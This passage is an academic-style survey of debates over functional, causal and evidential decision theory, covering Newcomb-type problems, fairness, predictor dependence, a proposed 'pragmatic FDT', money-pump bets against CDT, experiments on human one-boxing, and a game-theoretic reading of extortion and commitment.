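That difference in opportunities is why FDT does better on average over a population. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, an essay critical of FDT from an earlier online exchange, accepts that one-boxers are better off on average but denies that this bears on what is rational.

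Bentham's Bulldog argues that population averages do not always favour FDT either. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to fall ill. An agent following EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Bentham's Bulldog says that EDT agents are therefore healthier on average. A reply on LessWrong proposes comparing populations by scoring smoking as +1 and cancer as −10. Suppose that 10% of people have the lesion and get cancer whichever theory they follow. EDT agents, who don't smoke, then average −1, while CDT and FDT agents, who do, average 0. EDT agents do better on average only if following EDT is itself a sign of not having the lesion. The comparison therefore depends on how the people in each group came to follow their theory.

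Lifetime utility depends even more on circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares say that supporters of every theory would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that he would need to know what world she lives in. If she might carry a gene that causes cancer, he would hope to hear that she follows EDT, because that would be evidence that she lacks the gene. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would prefer any other theory. He adds that nobody could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT from moment to moment, so a real person would do best to follow a collection of rough rules.

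Schwarz asks how an engineer should design an agent to get the most utility over its life, and suggests changing what the agent cares about instead of its decision theory. His example is a prisoner's dilemma between a woman and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If she cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, silence is never worse by her lights. The combined sentence is 2 years instead of 10 if the clone stays silent, and 10 years either way if the clone confesses. One commenter objects that this gives up the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for reaching them. The objection is reasonable against the proposal as a theory of choice, but it does not show that such an agent would do worse in life.

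UDT wins by definition if theories are judged by prior expected utility, so Demski needs a further reason for adopting that measure. He argues that the theories are not symmetrical. An agent following CDT or EDT who could choose a decision procedure for later problems would often choose FDT by the standards of her own theory, whereas an agent following FDT would stay with FDT.

MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed sound rules about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, CDT could be the correct criterion for judging acts even if it recommends installing another procedure. Demski rejects this separation. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should determine which act is best. He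 shows that CDT lacks this agreement between procedure, policy and act, but a defender of CDT can deny that a correct theory must have it.

### Fair problems

No decision theory can do best in every imaginable world, because a demon could pay everyone who rejects a given theory and torture everyone who accepts it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand.

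Schwarz argues that the meaning of "depends" determines the result. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she cannot affect. He can see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks it is peculiar and designed to suit FDT.

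Demski agrees that the paper should have defined fairness, and proposes doing so with single-player game trees. A tree contains only choices, chance events and payoffs, so it cannot represent someone who punishes people for the theory they hold. This gives a precise class of problems in which the policy with the highest prior expected utility is well defined. But the modeller must still decide how to represent a predictor in the tree, and knowing that the problem is fair doesn't settle this. One-boxing is the better policy if the prediction follows from the agent's policy, while two-boxing is better if the prediction is modelled as a chance event that occurs before the agent moves.

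Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who puts a million dollars in a box for anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers end up richer. A LessWrong user replies that one can construct such a case against any theory, which is why people call these cases unfair. Bentham's Bulldog answers that Newcomb's problem also ties a reward to how someone would choose. The two cases differ because Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's choice in the problem she is facing, while Bentham's Bulldog's predictor responds to her choice in another problem. FDT's defenders can use that difference to exclude the case, but they still have to explain why the difference makes success in the remaining problems the mark of a rational agent.

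A commenter on Schwarz's essay offers a more ordinary case, which Schwarz then tidied up. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back, though she cannot force him to return it. She convinces him that before paying she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday, and that she would have paid only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. Fred ends up with $11 if FDT recommends returning the $9 and $10 if it does not, so if he follows FDT he returns it. The commenter chose small sums because the million in Newcomb's problem makes taking both boxes look greedy.

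Alice never asked which theory Fred follows. A Fred who follows CDT receives the same $20 as a Fred who follows FDT but keeps all of it, so he does better both on average and in this problem. A defender of FDT could call the case unfair because Alice's payment depends on what FDT recommends, not on what Fred does. But if Fred follows FDT, the theory treats its recommendation and his action as the same thing.

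### Procreation

Schwarz's best-known counterexample has a similar structure. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have been born. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children, and Schwarz concludes that in this situation FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents.

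Suppose that a good life is worth 10, a miserable one 4 and never existing 0. Let r be the man's probability that he would have existed even if FDT had recommended against procreating. The two recommendations are worth

V(procreate) = 4

V(do not procreate) = r × 10

Under FDT he procreates whenever r is below 0.4. Under CDT he does not, because he already exists and can have the good life.

Commenters dispute whether the comparison makes sense. One argues that the story leads to a regress. If the father procreated only because his own father would have reasoned the same way, the same must hold for every earlier generation, but the first man in the line had no such reason. Another says that the father cannot have faced the same choice, because his existence did not depend on it. Schwarz replies to both that the son does not need to know that his father faced an identical choice, only to have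 reason to believe it, and that CDT and EDT can handle this uncertainty without paradox. His reply counters the charge that the story is contradictory, but it does not settle what FDT recommends, which depends on how closely the son thinks his father's situation matched his own.

A commenter in 2022 makes a better objection, that the payoffs depend on which theory the agent follows. A CDT agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, but an FDT agent who chose not to procreate would never have lived. Whether this defends FDT successfully depends on whom one compares. If two men both have fathers who followed FDT, the one who follows CDT has a good life and the one who follows FDT has a miserable one. If whole families follow a single theory, the CDT family has no children and dies out, while the FDT family continues in misery.

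Schwarz says he cannot see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. They do better on average, but only if the average includes people who were never born, each with a utility of 0. Among people who actually live, CDT agents do better on average. Judging policies by the prior means including people who were never born, which many people will find harder to accept than including the empty boxes in Newcomb's problem.

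### Choosing between the standards

Bentham's Bulldog's last objection to the argument from utility is that a disposition can benefit someone without being rational. Critics of FDT can agree that it is useful to be known as someone who never gives in to blackmail, and still hold that someone already being blackmailed should pay. If a predictor rewards people for choosing irrationally, irrational people will naturally end up richer. The later essay *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* adds the case of a demon who tortures only very rational people, where even FDT's supporters should agree that being rational is not beneficial.

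FDT's critics assume that once an agent has observed which branch she is in, the other branches no longer count. FDT's supporters reject this, so the critics cannot rely on it as a premise both sides accept. A reply on LessWrong goes further, saying that to insist on the benefits available "at this point" is basically to assume CDT, and that the same reasoning would lead to two-boxing in the original Newcomb's problem. That overstates the critics' assumption, because EDT also satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, yet an agent who follows EDT takes one box when she cannot see inside.

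The supporters also assume that a rational agent should carry out a plan that it was rational to make. Another LessWrong commenter, who prefers EDT to both FDT and CDT, calls it wishful thinking to believe that the true theory must be consistent over time. A commenter on an essay by the blogger Schmied similarly argues that the best algorithm to choose need not output the rational act, just as the best moral rules may sometimes require an act that does not do the most good. Schmied replies that supporters of FDT and UDT are making a stranger claim, that the act which looks irrational on the spot is the correct one. He believes they are right but have not explained why.

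Part of the dispute is over the word "rational", and people could drop the word and still agree on which dispositions to cultivate. A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* opposes dropping it, because rationality concerns what an agent ought to do, which is the question the theories are meant to answer. An agent looking at a bomb, or at an unlucky coin, still has to choose what to do. Both sides can calculate what each policy was worth beforehand and what she will lose now by each act. Schwarz concedes that neither side can show from neutral premises which of these figures she should act on.

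## When a prediction depends on the policy

Accepting a loss in one branch can be worthwhile only if the policy that requires it changes what happens in another branch. In Newcomb's problem, leaving $1,000 behind is worthwhile only if the predictor would have made a different forecast for an agent with a different policy. A predictor can be accurate without meeting this condition. Suppose 90% of Scots take one box, 90% of the English take both, and a predictor looks only at passports. She is right 90% of the time, but a Scot who decides to take both boxes still finds the million in box B.

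### Testing for dependence

Researchers can test whether a prediction depends on the policy by changing people's policies and checking whether the forecasts change too. Suppose that before the predictor examines anyone, researchers persuade a random half of the participants to take one box and the other half to take both. If she relies on passports, her forecasts will be the same for both groups and her accuracy will fall to 50%. If she works out how each participant decides, she will forecast one box for the first group and two for the second.

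Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a formula for how much dependence is enough. He treats an agent's decision theory as a variable that an outsider could set, for example through education. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises when everyone follows a two-boxing theory instead of a one-boxing theory. If x is the small prize and z the large one, the average advantage of the one-boxing theory is

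z × Δ − x

The one-boxing theory does better whenever Δ exceeds x / z. With the usual prizes, x / z is 0.001, so a shift of more than a tenth of a percentage point in the predictor's forecasts is enough, but Δ is zero for the predictor who looks at passports.

A defender of CDT can accept all of this. Training that comes before the forecast causes it, and CDT agents would pay for such training. FDT adds that the forecast depends subjunctively on a choice the agent makes after the predictor has filled the boxes. The main objections to FDT concern this dependence. In the diagrams of *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a CDT agent intervenes on the act and an FDT agent on the rule that produces it.

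### Predictors who do not model the agent

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that most predictors would not need to run or represent the agent's algorithm. They might rely on the agent's nationality or past behaviour, or paint a box green knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour. A predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. FDT would apparently treat these forecasts as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for FDT.

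Abram Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. This objection is strongest when the agent knows that the predictor is accurate but not why. If a Scot knows that the predictor looks only at passports, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so EDT also favours taking both boxes, as it did for Neal's graduate student.

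Predictions based on past behaviour are harder to classify than those based on nationality. The forecast may depend on the agent's policy if she has followed it for years, since it may have shaped the record the predictor reads, but not if she adopted it this morning. FDT also has no agreed criterion for whether a decision procedure stays the same over time.

MacAskill's second objection is that FDT treats predictions and statistical regularities differently, although no sharp physical boundary separates them. Suppose a physical process, such as a gene, makes people tend to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. An agent following FDT regards this as a statistical regularity and takes both boxes. Now suppose a person inspects the gene and fills the box for those who have it. The same people find money as before, but MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend one-boxing,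 because somebody is now making a prediction. Between these cases are inspectors who only partly understand what they are doing, and the process itself could also be made gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch the recommendation.

FDT's supporters don't have to accept the first half of this argument. An inspector who reads only a gene would make the same forecast whatever the agent's decision procedure returned, so FDT's supporters can recommend taking both boxes with or without him. The gradual series is harder for them to answer because it ends with a predictor whose forecast does depend on the procedure.

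### The two calculators

MacAskill's third objection is that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the first displays 7336 and the second −7336. Nothing physical about the foreign calculator determines which algorithm it runs. If its minus sign means what ours does, it computes the sum and then negates it, but if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, it computes the same thing as the ordinary calculator in different notation.

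The same would apply to a predictor's simulation. The agent should take one box if the simulation runs her algorithm and both if it does not, but whether it does depends on how its outputs are interpreted. A more permissive account of computation creates the opposite problem. If any suitable mapping between physical states makes two processes the same, some part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm, and she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes.

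### Reasoning from a mathematical falsehood

Even if the predictor clearly runs the agent's algorithm, the agent has to consider what would follow if the algorithm returned a different output from its actual one. Mathematics fixes an algorithm's output for a given input, so at most one of the outputs she considers is possible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends taking two implies that box B would be empty, but also that box B would hold a million dollars, or a round square.

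He adds that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent, because she would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to adapt a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected-utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference, but the theorem requires coherent probabilities. It is also unclear what else the agent should hold fixed. If supposing a different output in one problem may change FDT's output in others, the theory could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

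*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online essay, shows that a single false sum can be read in several ways. If 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336, addition might make an exception for those two numbers, or "1048" might name some other number. The essay tentatively suggests turning Schwarz's objection into a method. If everything follows from a false supposition, the agent could discard any output from which she can prove a contradiction, leaving only the one FDT recommends. At best, this would identify a recommendation that FDT already makes, but FDT was supposed to reach its recommendation by comparing the options, and a discarded option has no value to compare. The essay also acknowledges that FDT does not yet have the formal axioms the method would need.

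Schwarz's own, simpler suggestion is that the agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such agents could exist, so she would not have to suppose anything impossible. According to *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply in defence of FDT, Bentham's Bulldog is more pessimistic and argues that nobody can ever define the required counterfactuals well.

### Pragmatic FDT

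A July 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT, or p-FDT, tries to do without a theory of impossible worlds. It also gives up the question of whether two algorithms are really the same. Instead, the agent looks for an isomorphism, a relabelling that turns one process into another. If f is the agent's decision process, g is a process elsewhere and φ relabels inputs and outputs, the two match when

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

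for every input x that matters to the decision. The two calculators match, since φ can leave the inputs alone and reverse the sign of the output. The procedure has four steps.

1. The agent works out which act CDT favours and its expected utility. This is her baseline.
2. She looks for processes in the world that are likely to be isomorphic to her own decision process.
3. For each candidate, she finds the policy that would be best if adopting it also fixed what the other process does. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her policy, as CDT holds.
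4. She adopts the best such policy if its expected utility exceeds the baseline. If none does, she takes the act that CDT favours.

An agent can judge whether another process matches her own using the kind of evidence programmers already use to compare programs. The easiest case is an exact copy or a faithful simulation. Two programs that sort a list by different methods also match in the relevant respect, because they return the same list. If the agent cannot inspect a process, she can test it on many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. She can also run randomised trials on a supposed predictor to find out whether its forecasts track decisions or only a gene.

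Suppose the agent thinks that box B is empty unless the predictor has simulated her accurately, and gives that a probability of q.

V(one box) = q × $1,000,000

V(baseline, both boxes) = $1,000

One-boxing is better once q exceeds 0.1%. At a probability of 1%, it is worth $10,000, ten times the baseline.

The result changes if B might be full anyway. Suppose the agent's baseline gives a 50% chance of a full box, whether or not the match is real. Two-boxing is then worth $501,000, and one-boxing beats it only if q exceeds 0.2%. But this baseline overstates the value of two-boxing, because if the match is real, a policy of two-boxing would leave B empty. Correcting for that brings the threshold back to 0.1%, which is Sjölander's ratio. The procedure as written therefore sometimes favours CDT more than its reasoning justifies.

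The second step is also vague. The agent is supposed to look for likely matches, but in this example a match with a probability of 1% is worth acting on. The proposal doesn't specify a probability below which she may ignore a candidate.

### From nationality to full simulation

The proposal answers MacAskill's charge of a sharp switch by saying that there are several switches, and that they belong where they fall.

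| Predictor | Connection to the agent's decision | Act under p-FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | None | Both boxes |
| Shrewd human judge | Real but limited | Usually both boxes |
| Full simulator | Nearly complete | One box |
| Full simulator, with an agent who can tell whether she is in the simulation | Complete, but she can exploit it | One box if simulated, both if real |

A Scot who keeps taking one box when the predictor goes by nationality overestimates how well she predicts. Once he understands her method, he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The agent in the last row gets the same amount by behaving differently when she knows that nobody is simulating her.

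The proposal's conclusion about the shrewd judge is hard to reconcile with the earlier arithmetic. Under the proposal, the agent will usually take both boxes because gut instinct is limited, and the judge will usually foresee this. But if sincerely adopting a one-boxing policy raises the chance of a full box by even 1 percentage point, the policy gains $10,000 on average and costs $1,000. Two-boxing is better only if the judge can detect almost nothing about the agent's real policy, or if the agent can fake sincerity.

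Pragmatic FDT handles the calculators best because it does not depend on which description of them is correct. It also has a reasonable answer about the US economy. A match is useful only if the agent can understand how changing her policy would change the other process, and nobody has proposed such a match between a person and an economy.

It concedes the objection about nationality but does not answer MacAskill's complaint about motivation. The sharp switch is less troubling when the agent is uncertain about the predictor, because the value of one-boxing rises smoothly with q and the two acts are worth the same at the threshold. But MacAskill's series can include predictors whose workings the agent knows completely. She then has no uncertainty about the mechanism for q to represent, and she has to decide how much resemblance counts as a match.

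Schwarz's objection also now applies to a different supposition. The agent no longer supposes that arithmetic is different, but she still supposes that choosing a policy now settles what a simulation did earlier. Testing can show that the two processes give the same outputs, but not that she should treat the earlier output as hers to choose, which a defender of CDT denies. By the proposal's own account, considering an act one will not take involves a false premise, and the procedure is meant to stop the agent from reasoning far enough to reach a contradiction. A predictor who rewarded the agent for choosing her second-best policy would still defeat the procedure.

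### A bet that CDT agents lose

An agent who ignores the connection between choice and forecast can also lose money. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can say that she did as well as she could, because she never had a chance at the million dollars. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that she pays to take, even though she could keep her money by declining.

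A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so his expected result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent uses his probabilities for what is already in the boxes, without treating his choice as evidence about their contents. Let p₀ be his probability that the seller expected him to buy nothing, p₁ his probability that she expected him to buy the first box, and p₂ his probability that she expected him to buy the second.

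P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of containing $3. That box seems to be worth at least $0.50 more than it costs, so he buys it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer can also make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday the CDT agent treats his own Tuesday purchase as an event to predict. He expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. According to the proposal for pragmatic FDT, CDT agents cannot believe in reliable predictors of themselves, but this buyer plainly does on Monday, even though he does not use that belief when he chooses on Tuesday.

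Being hard to predict may not protect a CDT agent, because the seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right 51% of the time, she can profit by offering a prize between $2 and about $2.04. People are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The buyer could toss a coin, but a seller who can see him do so could empty both boxes, and CDT would then advise against tossing it.

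Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying either box. He thinks the agent should use her probabilities at the moment of choice. As she leans towards the first box, she comes to expect that it is empty, so the second looks better. As she then leans towards the second, the first looks better again. She should stay undecided, and if the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, she makes a profit on average. If the seller can foresee it, no option is stable, including buying nothing. Schwarz finds it intuitively better to buy nothing, but this preference does not follow from the rule he applies. He also sees some appeal in saying that rationality is silent here, neither requiring nor forbidding any option.

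Oesterheld and Conitzer call the bet a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but they do not claim that it refutes every theory that two-boxes. A cautious agent could consider several probability distributions and judge each act by the one that is worst for it. She would refuse to buy a box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Choosing a whole policy at the outset stops a CDT agent from paying the $0.20, but she would still buy a box if the sale were the only decision.

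The bet also doesn't favor FDT over EDT, since both avoid the loss. FDT may be vulnerable to a similar seller, for the reason given in MacAskill's first objection. Suppose she predicts buyers from statistical patterns in how people pick boxes, and the buyer knows her accuracy but not the patterns. If FDT treats those forecasts as mere correlations, its followers reason as CDT agents do, buy a box and lose money. Pragmatic FDT has the same weakness, because it falls back on CDT whenever the agent finds no match.

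### Recent analyses and experiments

In his August 2026 analysis, Neal reaches the opposite conclusion about statistical predictors. He describes Newcomb scenarios that people could actually stage, in which the predictor uses ordinary patterns and is accurate enough for EDT to favour taking one box. The participant has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal argues that once readers see how such a prediction works, they will agree that the participant should take both boxes.

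Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, where having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation is conscious and cannot tell that it is not the real participant. He concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box. Suppose the participant thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and cares about what the real person wins. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in B, an expected gain of $500,000. If she is the real person, it costs her $1,000, an expected loss of $500. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, choosing at random may be best.

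Neal and pragmatic FDT (p-FDT) therefore agree on what to do against the predictor who goes by nationality and against the full simulator, but for different reasons. Neal's reason has the same limits as the simulation reply in Bomb. If a predictor did not simulate the participant, only p-FDT might still favour taking one box, but Neal holds that no such predictor could be nearly perfect.

A study from May 2026 takes the dependence as given and tests whether an artificial agent can exploit it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that judges each policy by its worst expected result across the hypotheses it cannot rank by probability. It also keeps a record of the value of branches that its observations have ruled out, so that its later judgements agree with its earlier ones.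 Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability m of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy R, which ranged from 0.5 to 1, reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability m × (2R − 1) + (1 − R). The expected reward is

10 × [m × (2R − 1) + (1 − R)] + (1 − m)

This rises with m when R is above 0.55 and falls when R is below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent followed the best policy in each case, taking both boxes below that accuracy and one box above it.

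The programmers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Because the problem was fully specified, the agent's rule for handling the worst case made little difference, and an agent following EDT would one-box at the same accuracies. The result shows that an agent can plan correctly once it has a model of how the forecast depends on its policy, but learning such a model is harder. Aryal and colleagues cite work by James Bell and others, who found that one common type of learning agent can settle only on policies that still look best once the agent expects to follow them. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only such policy.

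Human participants often behave as if a forecast depends on their choice even when they have no evidence that it does. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. Box A held a guaranteed $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice and filled Box B accordingly, and told others that a random device had determined its contents. They did not say how accurate the AI was.

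| Study | Setting | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | AI prediction | 41.0% |
| | Random device | 26.0% |
| 2 (601 people) | AI prediction, without and with a chat beforehand | 45.0% and 42.0% |
| | Random device, without and with an interactive draw | 15.3% in both |
| 3 (303 people, imagined everyday choices) | AI prediction | 26.7% |
| | Human expert's prediction | 36.6% |
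| | No prediction | 10.6% |

Across the first two studies, the AI framing multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). In the third study, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect, which suggests that the effect is not specific to AI. In the fourth, 201 people played five rounds and learned the outcome after each. Among participants for whom the system always predicted two-boxing, 30.6% still took one box in the last round.

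The participants do not seem to have followed EDT's calculation. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value only if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second study, participants facing the AI estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, and the estimates of one-boxers and two-boxers did not differ significantly. Naito and Shirado suggest that people treat the forecast and their own intention as a single fact about what they will do, and then act in keeping with it.

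No AI system predicted anything in these studies. The contents of Box B did not depend on anyone's policy, so each person who took one box gave up $1 for nothing. Naito and Shirado estimate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% (if the system always predicts one-boxing) and 42.9% (if it always predicts two-boxing). Both figures are calculated with the prediction held fixed, as in CDT. Against a predictor who was nearly always right, the one-boxers would have earned more.

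Naito and Shirado do not call one-boxing irrational, because it can maximise expected utility for someone who believes that the forecast and the choice are correlated. Their participants had very little evidence for that belief. CDT and its rivals disagree about whether such a belief should count in favour of one-boxing, and the number of people who take one box cannot settle that disagreement.

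## Treating the predictor as a player in a game

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and Bomb follow fixed rules for filling a box or planting a bomb based on a forecast, and neither problem specifies what they gain by it. The July 2026 essay that proposed pragmatic FDT argues that many predictors behave like players in a game, who respond to the agent's policy because doing so benefits them. Game theorists have long known that a player can benefit from having a policy that would harm the player if carried out. If Bomb is a game of this kind, taking Left may be no stranger than refusing to pay a ransom.

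### Straight and counterfactual predictors

The essay distinguishes two types of predictor. A straight predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice, and her forecast does not visibly change the situation. The predictor in Newcomb's original problem is straight because her forecast affects only the contents of a closed box. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. In the transparent-box problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing box B full, and an agent who would then take both boxes hardly ever sees it full. The predictor in counterfactual mugging is of the same type, since after tails she pays according to what the agent would have done after heads. Another example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver takes a traveller stranded in the desert to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is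 safe.

The situation the predictor imagines may actually occur. An agent who would take only one box on seeing both full will nearly always face that situation. The predictor still counts as counterfactual, because the situation would have remained imaginary with a different agent.

According to the essay, a straight predictor lets people play a turn-based game out of order. It is as if the agent chose first and the predictor then filled box B to match. CDT has the same trouble even without the unusual order. If the predictor studies the agent beforehand but works out her forecast only after the agent has chosen, the choice still does not cause the forecast, so a CDT agent still takes both boxes.

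The predictor in Bomb can't be a straight predictor. A straight predictor would have to write the note before running the simulation, so the note couldn't contain any information about the bomb. For the note to be informative, the predictor must model how the agent would respond to it. She leaves the note and the bomb if the agent would take Right after reading the note, and leaves neither if the agent would take Left. She could instead search for a note that will come true, but she would then have to predict what the agent would do after reading each possible note, including those she never leaves.

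### Giving the predictor preferences

The essay first uses the Ultimatum Game to illustrate the link with game theory. A proposer proposes how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. Responders tend to reject lopsided offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones.

Suppose the sum is $10 and offers are in whole dollars. If the proposer knows that the responder would accept any positive amount, he offers her $1. If he knows that she would reject anything below $4, he offers $4. The second policy earns her $3 more, although it would require her to turn down $1 if he offered it. The proposer acts as a counterfactual predictor, since he works out how she would respond to an offer he isn't going to make.

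The essay claims that one can always redescribe a counterfactual predictor as a player who responds to the forecast in the way that serves her best. In an online discussion, Nicolas Macé made a similar connection using a Stackelberg game, in which a leader fixes a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. The agent is the leader and a perfect predictor is the follower. When another commenter asked what such a predictor's utility function would be, Macé conceded that some predictors may not maximise any utility, but thought a game-theoretic approach could still be useful where the predictor resembles an agent.

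The essay's "always" claim is trivially true if the predictor's utility can depend on the agent's policy, because we can assign her a utility of 1 for following her rule and 0 for breaking it. If her utility can depend only on what actually happens, the claim fails for counterfactual mugging. After tails, the predictor either hands over $10,000 or keeps it, and the agent does nothing either way. A predictor who cared only about actual events would therefore treat every agent alike, but this one pays some agents and not others.

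Suitable preferences exist for Bomb, and they are those of an extortionist. The predictor must like it best when she plants a bomb and the agent pays to take Right, second best when she plants no bomb, and least when she plants a bomb and the agent takes Left.

### The ransomware game

In the essay's version of Bomb, an attacker can encrypt a company's data (planting the bomb). The company can pay to recover the data (taking Right) or refuse and lose it (taking Left). Unlike in the original problem, refusal also hurts the attacker, who has wasted his effort and may attract the police.

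Suppose that paying costs the company $100 and losing the data costs it $10,000. The attacker gains $100 if the company pays and loses $50 if it refuses. The game tree has two stages.

1. The attacker decides whether to attack. If he does not, the game ends and both sides get $0.
2. If he attacks, the company decides whether to pay or refuse.

The table gives the company's result first and the attacker's second.

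| | Company's policy is to pay | Company's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks | −$100, +$100 | −$10,000, −$50 |
| Attacker does not attack | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only his own. This game has two in which neither side randomizes. In one, the attacker attacks and the company pays. The attacker would give up $100 by staying away, and the company would lose another $9,900 by refusing. In the other, the company's policy is to refuse and the attacker does not attack. Attacking would cost him $50, and the company cannot improve on $0.

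The company doesn't have to refuse every time to deter him. If it refuses with probability r, an attack is worth

$100 × (1 − r) − $50 × r

to the attacker, which is negative once r exceeds two-thirds.

Only the first equilibrium is subgame-perfect, meaning that each player's plan is also best for that player from every point of the game onward. One finds it by working backwards from the end of the tree. Once the attacker has encrypted the data, the company loses $100 by paying and $10,000 by refusing, so it pays. The attacker foresees this and attacks. The second equilibrium is not subgame-perfect because it relies on the company refusing to pay if attacked, which would be against its interests. Game theorists call this an incredible threat.

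The result changes if the company is a Stackelberg leader, meaning that it commits to a policy and the attacker sees that policy before he moves. If the company commits to paying, he attacks and it loses $100. If it commits to refusing, he stays away and it loses nothing. The company therefore commits to refusing, and the players reach the second equilibrium.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) analyses an abstract game with the same structure. The two players are Row, who picks a row, and Col, who picks a column. Row's payoff comes first in each pair.

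| | Col plays left | Col plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If Row moves first, Col does better by playing left whatever Row does, so Row plays top and each gets 2. But suppose Col can commit in advance to playing right after top and left after bottom. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so he plays bottom and Col gets 3. Col corresponds to the company, and top to an attack. Col's commitment has to be conditional, because committing to a single column would gain him nothing.

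Harrenstein and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment and an ordinary strategy for the game tree are mathematically the same object. "Refuse if he attacks" is not a credible threat if the company can reconsider after the attack, but it is a profitable commitment if the company cannot. A commitment also works only if the other player believes it.

### Whether an accurate forecast can replace a commitment

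The essay concludes that an agent who takes Left and dies is not acting irrationally. She dies because she follows a good policy, and players in games often accept a loss in one branch to gain in others. The essay does not claim that the word "rational" settles whether an agent should keep a commitment that no longer benefits her, which it describes as one of the oldest disputes in game theory.

The ransomware game supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Without commitment, the standard analysis selects the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the company pays, and this agrees with FDT's critics. Game theory favours refusal only if the company commits to its policy in advance and the attacker can observe it, but the agent in Bomb never made a commitment. The dispute is therefore over whether an accurate forecast puts an agent in a leader's position even without commitment.

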